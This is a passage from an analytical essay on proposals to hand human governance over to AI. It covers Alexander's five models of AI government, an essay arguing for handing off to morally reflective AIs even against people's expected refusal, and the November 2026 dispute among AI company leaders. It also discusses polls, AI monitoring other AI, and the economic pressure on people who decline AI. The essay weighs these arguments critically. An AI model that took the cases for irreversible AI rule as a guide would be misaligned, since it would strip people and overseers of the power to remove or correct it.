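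This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that accepting AI rule betrays the human species. It is less clear how well the aristocrats did. One reader of Beren's post said that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that we notice the royal families who survived, and gave the French royals and the Qing dynasty as counterexamples. A third cited an estimate that eighteenth-century Europe had three or four million nobles, about 2 per cent of the population, so today's rich titled families are a small remnant. Nobody in the discussion gave figures for what happened to a typical aristocrat.

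The analogy takes for granted that even a ruined count was still a citizen. His grandchildren could go to court, work in the factory, marry into the owner's family and eventually vote. The industrialists who had displaced his class needed the same food, air and police as he did. Humans who lose power to AIs can't be sure that they will keep such rights and opportunities, or that the AIs will need the same things they do.

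Barnett answered a similar worry in the online discussion of Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He wrote that each of us is already helpless against the rest of society, and that we live safely because the law protects us. He argued that humans in an AI economy could live as retired people do now, comfortably and without working, on savings, investments and welfare. A commenter, Ian Turner, asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. He also asked why AIs wouldn't end up owning everything if they were better than people at managing capital.

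Turner seems to have the stronger argument. The law protects a weak person today largely because everyone else is about as weak on their own and needs the same protection. AIs might well keep laws for dealing with one another, but they wouldn't have to extend them to humans.

In other ways the analogy may be too pessimistic. One commenter on *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* pointed out that other groups gained on the aristocrats by earning wages. Competition among AIs that anyone can copy would push their wages down to little more than their running costs, and humans start out with all the wealth. If the AIs were also aligned, humans would be like aristocrats whose workers and managers all sincerely wanted to make them richer. Real aristocrats never had that advantage, so their fate may tell us little about what would happen with aligned AI.

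The analogy also suggests more choice than most people have. A duke could at least decide whether to sell his field, but Barnett has conceded that, in an important sense, "we" aren't deciding whether to develop AI, since only a small number of people are. He compares this to the adoption of farming, which ended hunter-gatherers' way of life and which he thinks was worth it. His argument is that the result will be good, and it would apply equally well if nobody had been asked.

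### If everyone says yes

Suppose that nobody puts pressure on anyone, and that every single person chooses freely. Humanity could still disappear.

A voluntary handover might begin with a widow who orders a digital copy of her husband. She could have one that is happy to serve her and doesn't mind being switched off, but it wouldn't be much like him, so she asks for one that wants its freedom. A couple decide to raise a digital child. A dying man has his mind copied into a computer. People grow fond of these minds, believe that they have feelings, and support them when they ask for wages, then property, then the vote. Digital minds can multiply much faster than people, so after some decades they hold most of the wealth and most of the votes. Fewer and fewer people have biological children, until the last human dies at 104, in comfort and with her digital relatives beside her.

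A consistent defender of personal choice will say that nobody has been wronged. The widow got what she asked for. No one has a right to demand that strangers have babies, and humans who were never born don't exist, so they can't complain. When all the young people of a mountain village move to the city, the village dies, and we can be sad about that without blaming anyone. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans lose their dominance but keep their lives, rights and a decent share of wealth. But Barnett is defending something milder than extinction, since humans and AIs go on living together in his peaceful future.

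The opposite answer is that people can each choose freely and still end up with an outcome none of them wanted. Suppose a town has 1,000 people. Each handover gives the person who makes it 10 points, but takes 0.02 points from every resident, including her, because it slightly weakens the town's human institutions. She comes out 9.98 points ahead whatever the others do, so she hands over control. When all 1,000 do the same, each gains 10 points and loses 20. They would all have preferred that nobody hand over control, but none of them had that option. If the people in the story wanted humanity to continue and had no way to decide this together, they do have a complaint.

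In addition, some choices in the story were collective. Buying a digital husband is a private matter, but giving him a vote takes a law or a court ruling and dilutes the neighbours' votes. Anyone who objected at that point was overruled through ordinary politics or the courts. Even a new majority with exactly human values might then decide that biological people cost too much to keep, as a human government might if supporting one small group cost a trillion dollars.

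Barnett hopes that people will come to see advanced AIs as people too, and will mind losing control less. One reader of Beren's post asked whether this was just "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over". If people can learn to approve of any outcome, their eventual approval is poor evidence that the outcome was good.

The answer depends on what counts as choosing freely. If everyone knew where their choices were leading, could have agreed to stop, and went ahead anyway, it is hard to identify a victim, and the end of humanity would be a loss without being a wrong. But everyone would have to agree on the common decisions as well as the private ones, and eight billion people will never do that.

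### People who want one rule for all

Letting each person choose takes a side, although its supporters present it as neutral. Nozick's framework rules out both human government of the whole Earth and AI government of it. People who want either one get only a community among other communities. Adopting the framework therefore imposes it on both groups, just as they would like to impose their preferred form of rule on everyone else.

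Nozick expected this objection. He distinguished utopians who would force everyone into their pattern from those who hope to persuade everyone and those who are content if their pattern exists somewhere. His framework allows the last two but not the first. He didn't regard this as a defect, because no arrangement can satisfy a person who is satisfied only when others don't get what they want. The framework also forbids much less than its rivals, since even people who want to live under a dictator can found a community and appoint one.

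This reply works well enough against a successionist, or a traditionalist who can't bear the thought of AI-governed cities across the ocean. It does much less for a woman who fears what those cities might do to her. She wants protection from harm, which both Mill and Nozick accept as a reason for using force, and has no wish to improve anyone else's life. The reply also doesn't help someone who wants a good that people can only have in common, such as a world without superintelligence, because living in a place without one is a poor substitute if there is one nearby.

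Even people who accept the framework would need some common rules before anyone could choose. They would have to agree on how much risk to the neighbours counts as harm, how old a child must be to leave, and whether the widow's digital husband is a person who can claim a free ticket out. People can't each settle these questions for themselves, because the army that guards the borders can follow only one set of answers.

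## The case for deciding together

Control of an army is the clearest example of something people can't choose one by one, because whoever commands the force in a territory commands it for everyone who lives there. The same is true of police. Suppose a town of 10,000 people puts an AI in charge of its police against the votes of 3,000 of them. The patrols can't skip those 3,000, because a drunk driver is as likely to hit one of them as anyone else.

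Courts are also hard to divide. If a woman who trusts an AI judge drives into a man who trusts only human judges, someone has to decide who pays, and one driver will get a judge they rejected. Other effects cross national borders. If an AI governing one country cooled the climate by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, it would also dim the sunlight over countries that had refused AI government.

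In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that people who can't avoid living side by side have to submit to a common law, because nobody is safe while each person acts on his own idea of what is right. On this view, people who oppose the common decision may try to change it, but they can't exempt themselves from it.

Governments can divide more of their powers than this suggests, though. The Ottoman Empire let Christians and Jews settle marriages in their own religious courts, and India still has different family laws for different religions. A country could let a couple take their divorce to an AI judge if both agreed. But the Ottomans had one army, and a dispute between members of two communities needed a court with power over both. A country can't divide the use of force, the settlement of conflicts between people who live by different rules, or protection from dangers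 that threaten everyone. An AI that held these powers would also rule the people who objected to it.

Many people accept all this and still disagree completely about whether an AI should ever hold such powers.

### Five ways for AI to govern

Alexander is open to letting AIs govern. His October 2026 defence of handoverism treats the state as a service provider that supplies order, coordination and redistribution, and he thinks the wish to have a human at the top comes from a nationalist outlook. Towns would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it more safely than people, he argues, and he asks why robots shouldn't also make laws. One answer is that a town can sack a bad rubbish contractor because the contractor doesn't command the police, as a government does. A voter may want to keep the power to remove her government even if she doesn't care whether her rulers are human.

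Alexander describes five arrangements, from weakest to strongest, and warns that all of them are speculative. The weakest, Kemalist AI, covers only the armed forces, whose AI soldiers would be loyal to democracy itself. Today a president who wants to be a dictator needs workers to keep the economy running and soldiers to obey him, and enough of them believe in democracy to stop him. AI could replace both groups. If the president commanded the AI soldiers, he could seize power whenever he liked, and if he needed the agreement of a few other high officials, they could seize it together. Alexander considers requiring 51 per cent of voters to approve every order with private digital keys, but doubts that any country would do it.

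He wants a permanent solution because the defenders of democracy have to win every time and a dictator has to win only once. Suppose the chance of a successful coup is 1 per cent a year. The chance that democracy survives a century is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

On these numbers, even an AI army with a one in five chance of turning out badly would be safer over any period longer than about 22 years, since 0.99²² ≈ 0.80. But this assumes that people could never lower the yearly risk, and that a bad AI army would be no worse than a human dictator, who would eventually die.

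"Kemalist" refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Generals who saw themselves as guardians of his principles overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. An AI army loyal to democracy would have the same problem, because it would have to judge when a government had stopped being democratic. Citizens could not each choose whether to accept this army.

The President Claude proposal would give AI control of the executive as well as the army. Loyal soldiers don't prevent a psychopath from winning an election with AI-made propaganda, so Alexander imagines an American ballot in 2028 with four human politicians and a perfectly aligned version of Claude. The AI can't lie, has no selfish goals, and has opinions closer to yours than any other candidate's. The winner governs everyone, so individuals can't decline this arrangement either. But it may be easier to undo than the AI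 army, because a president serves a limited term, while nobody votes on the army again. If voters really can replace the AI after four years, they have only delegated power to it.

In the Parliament of Angels, citizens' own AIs would negotiate and vote on laws. Elected representatives may be corrupt, and voters who decide directly may not have time to read the bill. Alexander's example is a Californian ballot proposal, the End Homelessness Act, that gives one cent to ending homelessness and $10 billion to a special interest. A personal AI would read the whole proposal. Part of the choice here is individual, since a woman could cast her own vote while her neighbour's AI cast his, if it copied his views faithfully. But she couldn't decline the laws that the AIs passed, and she would be bargaining alone against millions of AIs that never tire.

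Night Watchman takes its name from an old term for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them. An AI in this role would hold supreme force but use it for little beyond that protection. It could stop a small group with very advanced weapons from destroying everyone, and it might even guarantee a two-world split. Neighbours could live very differently under such an AI, but none of them could opt out of it.

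The last proposal, God, removes the limits. Teslo quotes Alexander as saying that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. This would solve any problem a wise and benevolent ruler could solve, including mistakes in the orders people might otherwise have given the AI. But nobody could decline unless the AI allowed it. It also matters a great deal who has to be satisfied that the AI is aligned, because a laboratory might be convinced by tests that most of humanity had never heard of.

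### Leaving it to a better judge

Alexander wants AI to serve the interests people have, whereas the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants it to work out what is right and act on it, even where this differs a lot from what people now believe. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published Bentham's Bulldog's guest essay, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, in June 2026.

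The case rests on three advantages that AI might have. Its makers can aim to make it virtuous, whereas human evolution had no such aim. It could be far more intelligent than people, and it could decide quickly enough to keep up with rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog compares a future run according to the correct values, one run on a compromise between reasonable moral views, and one that nobody guides. He guesses that each has less than a tenth of the value of the one before, which would leave the unguided future with under 1 per cent of the value of the best. With differences that large, almost any loss of human control would seem worth accepting for a better future, but a reader who doubts these guesses has much less reason to hurry.

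Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over control to AIs today, and would first want strong evidence that they weren't secretly scheming. The AIs would need to be better philosophers than the best humans, and to have stable preferences but be willing to revise their values for good reasons. They would also need a record of good decisions in lower-stakes roles, such as running a company. There would then need to be a period in which people made the big decisions mostly in consultation with them.

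The essay compares the result to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to other people. But most of us put up with representatives because they face another election. Voters who couldn't remove the AIs would be in a very different position, even if the AIs kept improving their own values.

Bentham's Bulldog also expects humans to ignore correct moral advice. One example is the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Even if people learned that they ought to create such a world, they probably wouldn't, and Bentham's Bulldog counts this against leaving them in charge. This makes people's expected refusal a reason to override it, and it is hard to see how a handover justified this way could rest on anyone's consent.

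A compromise in the same essay is easier to accept. Humans would keep control of the surrounding region of space, and the AIs would pursue the greatest value in distant places. Many people might agree, since most have no plans to use distant galaxies. But humanity would have to make this bargain once, for everybody, including those who thought a civilisation of superintelligences too dangerous at any distance.

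### The dispute of November 2026

On 11 November, Teslo brought handover to a wider audience by objecting to the version in which everything goes well. An employee of a large AI laboratory had told her that he didn't prefer permanent rule by AI, but that he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and that it was at least better than everyone dying. She described this outcome as a comfortable life in a civilisation whose direction humans no longer decided, and she doubted that anyone could establish beforehand that the ruling AI was benevolent.

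Leaders of AI companies soon said similar things. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future, and that asking them to give up all control in return for a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which Zvi Mowshowitz summed up on 19 November as opposition to handing off the future to AIs. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

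Three days later, the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) linked these statements to Anthropic. It cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also mentioned an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box" and quoted Ball, who called the view extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety but added that not all of them think it good. Someone can expect a handover, as Teslo's acquaintance did, without wanting one.

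Mills reported that supporters of handing over control compare government to driving. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer, and that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI prevents disasters better than anyone. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers can count crashes over millions of journeys and take a bad model off the road, but the world would get only one trial of an AI government that nobody could remove.

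Amodei replied the same day. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since antiquity that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, we shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. In the statement, as printed by NDTV Profit, he says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

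The argument is powerful because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at governing. Bentham's Bulldog holds that, on several plausible views, a system of government is as good as its decisions, whether or not the people take part in making them. Anyone who believes this should also accept a good enough autocrat. Most people would reject even a kind and clever one, and Amodei asks them to reject rule by an AI too.

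Amodei's argument applies less clearly to an AI that people elect. President Claude would win power lawfully and could lose it the same way, so it wouldn't be an autocrat. Amodei rejects AI governance of any kind, and would presumably answer that people who elect an AI are no longer determining their own affairs. But people who elect a human they can't understand or influence also have little control over their affairs. His argument is strongest against an arrangement that voters couldn't later reverse.

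Amodei distinguished government from the automation of particular tasks, about which he has mixed views. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, remarked that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to separate the two. Amodei didn't say which questions about tasks belong to society and which to individual consumers, but his examples suggest how to divide them. Letting AI build ever stronger AI without supervision puts everybody at risk, so society should decide about it together. Some people would rather do a task themselves even if AI does it better, and that choice should be left to each person.

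Critics weren't satisfied with Amodei's reply. In a February interview with The New York Times, he had said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and The Straits Times noted that his reply left such remarks unaddressed. He did answer one of them, about autonomous weapons, by pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let its existing models be used for such weapons. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz, however, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The outside evidence doesn't settle what Amodei privately thinks, but wanting AI to control medical equipment such as ventilators is compatible with wanting voters to keep control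 over government officials.

Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with him. Commercial motives were easy to find on every side. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time a week earlier, and Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that they fell below their opening price that day.

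Researchers at the laboratories also rejected handover. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, disavowed what Ball had called the silent consensus. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who joined OpenAI to work on safety, argued that humans should keep control, and he at least outlined how they might do it.

Jack Despain Zhou's objection would apply even if humans kept every government office. One moment that troubled him, described in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), was when a friend set a world record in a computer game after a couple of days of prompting Claude. The friend had never played the game at that level. People who feel as he does want to keep doing things themselves as well as making the decisions, and a vote alone won't give them that.

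### Whether there is a stable alternative

Mowshowitz opposes handover, but he harshly criticizes its other opponents because he thinks every alternative he has heard either involves something worse or would not last long. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI in the first place. He thinks most company leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan, so they say agreeable things about democracy.

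Competition could end human control even if every rival wanted to keep it. Suppose two companies use the same AI, which makes better decisions than any manager. One company has managers review every decision, and the other lets the AI act immediately. The second will usually win, and so will an army that does the same. Each rival therefore has a reason to take people out of its decisions, so a rule that keeps people in charge works only if it binds all the rivals.

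Barak proposes using AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Aligned AIs would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. He admits that on the present path humans would quickly lose control, and his plan needs a limit on the speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz objects that Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce such a limit.

But Mowshowitz's own alternative, a ban on superintelligence, has a similar weakness, because it also has to hold against every company and country that might gain by breaking it. He can fairly reply that a ban would be easier to police, since inspectors can look for very large data centres but can't watch every manager to check whether an AI is really making the decisions. Neither plan yet has the common decision it needs. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, asks for a more modest first step, which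 is for companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. Without such reports, voters might learn of a handover only after it had happened.

### What the public says

About eight in ten US adults think it is "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported the result on 8 October. The poll is a weak test of opinion on handover, because even Alexander could agree if human control meant the freedom to choose an AI government.

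The firm Blue Rose Research asked about handover more directly. It surveyed slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, and Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, published the results on 28 November. Her summaries of the questions give these figures:

| View, as Teslo summarises it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Opposes legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Wants humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
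| Sees an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Rejects living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Wants no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Teslo points out that these people were rejecting AI that works as its makers hope, not AI that goes wrong. The gap between 68 and 59 per cent suggests that the wording affects the answers, though no plausible wording would turn this opposition into support. The last line matters most to anyone who wants to stop superintelligence altogether, and it falls short of a majority. Someone who doesn't want to live under AI rule may not want to forbid it to others, so the 59 per cent could include supporters of personal choice as well as supporters of a ban.

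Americans also distinguish between AI's effect on them and its effect on society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported in October 2026 on an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally, but only 42 per cent said it was good for society. At least 8 per cent must therefore think AI is good for them but not for society. Sixty-two per cent, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. People can fear this and still use AI every day, because one person stopping does almost nothing to reduce the risk for everybody.

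Nobody has comparable figures for AI researchers. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a larger share inside the companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, and the estimate was informal and not based on a survey. If it is roughly right, the people closest to the technology are far more willing to hand over control than the public, who would have to live with the result.

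### Who counts as "together"

All these polls surveyed Americans. An AI president would take office under the US constitution, but its decisions about weapons and trade would affect nearly everyone else. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a bare majority of them is about 2 per cent of humanity. If everyone affected by superintelligence should have a say in its control, a vote in one country is far from enough.

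A world vote has its own problems. There is no world electorate, and many governments don't hold free elections, so a vote among governments would let a few rulers decide for billions of people who never chose them. A world vote could also impose an AI on a small country whose citizens had unanimously refused it. People who oppose rule by AI in defense of national self-determination would be unlikely to accept that outcome just because other countries had voted for it.

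A country with enough chips and electricity can build superintelligence without anyone else's agreement, but a country that refuses it will still have to live with it unless other countries refuse too. The Los Angeles Times notes that Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and leaders elsewhere can make the same argument about America. A joint refusal is therefore both the most important collective decision and the easiest for a single government to spoil. An agreement among the few countries able to build superintelligence would be far from a decision by humanity, but it might be enough to keep the choice open for everyone else.

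### What a majority may impose

Suppose these problems were solved and 60 per cent of the right electorate voted for permanent AI government. The other 40 per cent would lose their say for good, and so would everyone who came later. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. He used mortality tables to calculate that a law should lapse after 19 years. Countries have rarely followed him, but they do let later majorities repeal most earlier decisions. A majority that permanently hands government to AI overrules every future majority, however large.

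Anyone who believes in deciding together therefore has a reason to oppose a permanent handover, however large the vote for it. The same reasoning counts against a constitutional clause banning AI government for all time, but not against an ordinary ban, which a parliament can lift, or an AI president whom voters can actually remove.

A higher threshold would help with decisions that are hard to reverse but not quite permanent. Amending the US constitution requires the agreement of three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states could block Alexander's AI president. Supporters would be right to complain that a minority was holding them back, but the minority could do so only until they won over enough of those states.

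A majority also needs a reason to decide something for everyone. People have to decide on an army together because two people on the same street can't have different ones. No such reason applies to the retired teacher's savings, or to a patient who prefers an AI doctor while the woman next door sees a human one. If the woman who declines AI can still have what she wants, each person can choose separately. That isn't possible with AI police or an AI army. Her job is a harder case, because no law stops her from working without AI, but her employer may not want to keep her if she does.

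## Whether people who decline could keep their way of life

An accountant who refuses to use AI may need a day for work that her colleagues finish in an hour. Clients won't pay for the extra hours, and each colleague who lets an AI do the books makes her position a little worse. Some holdouts might live apart, but most would probably stay in the same towns as the people who accepted. Personal choice is worth much less to them if declining means losing their jobs, their friends or their say in public affairs.

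### A hundred people

The earlier example of a town of 1,000, in which everyone hands over control and everyone loses, has no holdouts in it. A smaller version can include one. Out of 100 people, each one who hands over gains 10 points and costs every other person c points. If n people hand over, the scores are:

- for a person who hands over, 10 − (n − 1)c
- for a person who declines, −nc

Whatever the others do, a person scores 10 points more by handing over than by declining. How everyone ends up depends on c.

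| | c = 0.2 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody hands over | 0 each | 0 each |
| All 100 hand over | 10 − 99 × 0.2 = −9.8 each | 10 − 99 × 0.05 = +5.05 each |
| 99 hand over, one declines | the holdout ends at −19.8 | the holdout ends at −4.95 |

When c is 0.2, the group is in a collective trap, like the town of 1,000, because everyone ends up worse off when each person makes the choice that is best for them. When c is 0.05, free choice benefits everyone who accepts but harms the one person who declines, even though she only carries on as before. The threshold between the two cases is c = 10/99, or about 0.1.

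In the trap, the 99 people who hand over control would vote for a ban, so the holdout would have their support. At 0.05 none of them would, because a ban would leave each of them about five points worse off. A holdout may therefore be in a weaker political position when the handover goes well for everyone else.

A person who declines to hand over control may not be worse off when others do. For example, she would benefit if her neighbours' AIs found a cure for her illness. Whether other people's handovers help or harm her, and by how much, probably differs between her job, her vote and her friendships.

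### Wages and prices

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and five co-authors argue that the economy serves people mainly because it depends on them. Pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Most people can buy what they want because they can do work that somebody needs. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, their wages stop, and firms have less reason to make what they want.

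A company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, while an accountant takes years to train. Employers also owe human workers a minimum wage and safe conditions, which they don't owe an AI. Firms and students may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, so accountancy courses could close before AI can do the whole job.

These pressures would eventually affect people who accept AI too, but they would affect holdouts first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs working alone. An accountant who declines AI would therefore compete first with colleagues who use it.

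Some employers already press people to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) notes that the e-commerce company Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that even students who would rather not use AI felt they had to.

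The most detailed evidence comes from a medical-device company in China. For *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had the text of every query staff sent to the company's internal AI assistant. Only 14.8 per cent of employees tried the assistant in its first month. The company then ordered about 5,000 of them to send at least 200 queries a month, and fined those who repeatedly fell short 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. Another 31.2 per cent first used the assistant in April, and 9.1 per cent in May. On these figures, roughly 45 per cent had still not used it two months into the mandate.

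Many of those who complied did so only nominally. Under the 200-query rule, 31 per cent of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work, and activity jumped as the monthly deadline approached. In July headquarters cut the target to 100. Some branches applied the change at once, others later and 15 not at all that year, so Gong and colleagues could compare them. The lower target reduced queries by 30 per cent, and about 90 per cent of the drop was in repeated or unrelated queries. Among more than 500 sales staff, monthly sales rose by 7 per cent.

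The mandate clearly got people who had ignored the tool to use it. But sales rose when the pressure eased, so the company had been pushing its staff further than its own interest required, which an employer has good reason to stop doing. The study is less relevant to the accountant, whose employer would profit from replacing her methods. The assistant also mainly found and summarised information, so employees who used it were delegating and could go back to searching for themselves.

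AI might also make the things holdouts buy much cheaper. Say the accountant's monthly pay falls from $3,000 to $2,100 while all prices halve. She can then buy 40 per cent more than before, even though her colleagues now earn far more than she does. If she only wants to live as well as she used to, she is no worse off.

But some prices may not fall. Kulveit and his co-authors warn that AI systems could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a woman who declines has an income of $3,000 and pays $1,000 in rent, leaving her $2,000. If her income falls to $2,100, her rent rises to $1,500 and everything else halves in price, she has $600 left after rent, which buys what $1,200 used to buy. She could end up unable to afford a flat even if films and legal advice were nearly free.

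### Firms and investors

The accountant might look for an employer who also prefers to do without AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a reason to doubt that such employers would last. He argues that natural selection occurs, in biology or outside it, wherever there is variation, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks applies this to AI systems, but competing firms can also meet these conditions. Some let AI make decisions and some don't, firms keep and copy methods that work, and the more profitable ones grow. Hendrycks says that companies and countries that resist giving control to AI are outcompeted.

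Human-run firms can lose most of their market share even if no owner changes her mind. Suppose human-run and AI-run firms each start with half the market, and the human-run firms grow by 2 per cent a year while the AI-run firms grow by 10 per cent. After 30 years the human-run firms are about 80 per cent larger, but their share of the market has fallen to about 9 per cent. An investor who buys only human-run firms gets richer but has less and less influence over what the economy produces.

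Hendrycks also expects competition to favour selfish AIs, meaning ones that spread themselves at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told not to break it. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. Dog breeders, for example, often choose to breed docile animals. AI developers can do the same, so even intense competition might not produce selfish machines. Boudry still accepts, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), that Darwinian selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures.

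The domestication argument answers the fear of selfish AI well, but it gives people who decline little reassurance that they could keep their way of life. An obedient AI will take an accountant's clients as surely as a selfish one, and perhaps faster, because people will trust it with more work.

Selection is weaker where people can choose whom they deal with. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who may adopt an AI that commits them to cooperate. Selfish people who can see this commitment exploit it, and support for such AIs declines over time. But if everyone can see which AI a person uses and can refuse to deal with her, there is a stable outcome in which even selfish people adopt the cooperative kind. People who decline could likewise protect themselves by trading with one another, as long as the law lets them turn others away. They would still need enough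 members to supply their own food, tools and medicine.

Another, simpler objection to the economic argument comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. It points out that humans would still own the capital, so they would receive all the income if AIs earned no wages, and most of it if competition kept AI wages low. This is a persuasive reply to the claim that humanity as a whole must become poor. But the notes concede that a small fraction of humans would own most of the capital, and an accountant without shares would have no dividends to live on. If she bought shares in AI-run firms, her income would depend on the handover she declined.

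### Political influence

Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and his co-authors think this need has done as much as elections, and perhaps more, to keep states acting in their citizens' interests. A government funded by taxes from AI companies and equipped with AI police could ignore a protest or a strike with few consequences. People would still vote, but officials would rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws.

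Most of this would weaken people whether or not they use AI, but holdouts would also lack the personal AI representatives they had turned down. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that such representatives, like those in Alexander's Parliament of Angels, might solve many of the problems of oversight.

Critics disagree about how far the loss would go. According to the same notes, it is hard to see how presidents and heads of AI companies could lose power if their AIs were aligned, since a truthful AI would warn them and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. On this view, power would end up with a small group of humans. Whether those humans or the AIs hold power matters a great deal for the future of the species, but it hardly matters to the accountant, who loses her influence either way.

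Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more hopeful criticism that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour can start a run on a sound bank, for example. Fear of AI could therefore produce strikes, new political parties or violent conflict long before AI could do everyone's job.

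Polls show hostility to AI rule, so some resistance is likely. It would have to come early to succeed, though, because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. Kulveit and his co-authors add that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Jedlička shows that the outcome is less certain than their paper suggests, but not that holdouts would win.

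### Schools and friends

When most conversation and entertainment pass through AI systems, a person who avoids those systems misses more and more of what her friends are doing. Kulveit and his co-authors think that some parts of culture might eventually be inaccessible without AI, much as courts are hard to use without a lawyer. Human culture could still flourish on a small scale, which they compare to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists produce remarkable work but have little influence on the countries around them.

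Social media provides the clearest measurement of this pressure. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with more than 1,000 US college students, using choices that could lead to real payments. They first asked how much money a student would need to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to leave together, themselves included. On average, users would pay $24 for this on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay something.

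This is the trap with c at 0.2, at least for those students. They use the product because others do and would prefer a world without it. The most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out. The sample was far from random, since only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The researchers also tested map apps, which don't harm non-users, and users put a large positive value on them even when they considered everyone losing them.

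AI at school seems closer to TikTok than to maps in how hard it is to refuse when others use it. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for a teenager. Parents would pay more when more of the other teenagers used AI. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) reports that information about the risks changed parents' attitudes but not what they would pay. Parents who worry about the risks may still buy a subscription, because a child without AI has to compete with those who use it for the same university places.

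AI companions may work differently. *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) estimates, after a correction, that a free romantic companion benefits its users, and calls this the mirror image of the social media trap. But the estimate covers only users, and a man whose friends spend their evenings with AI companions may be lonelier even if he never tries one.

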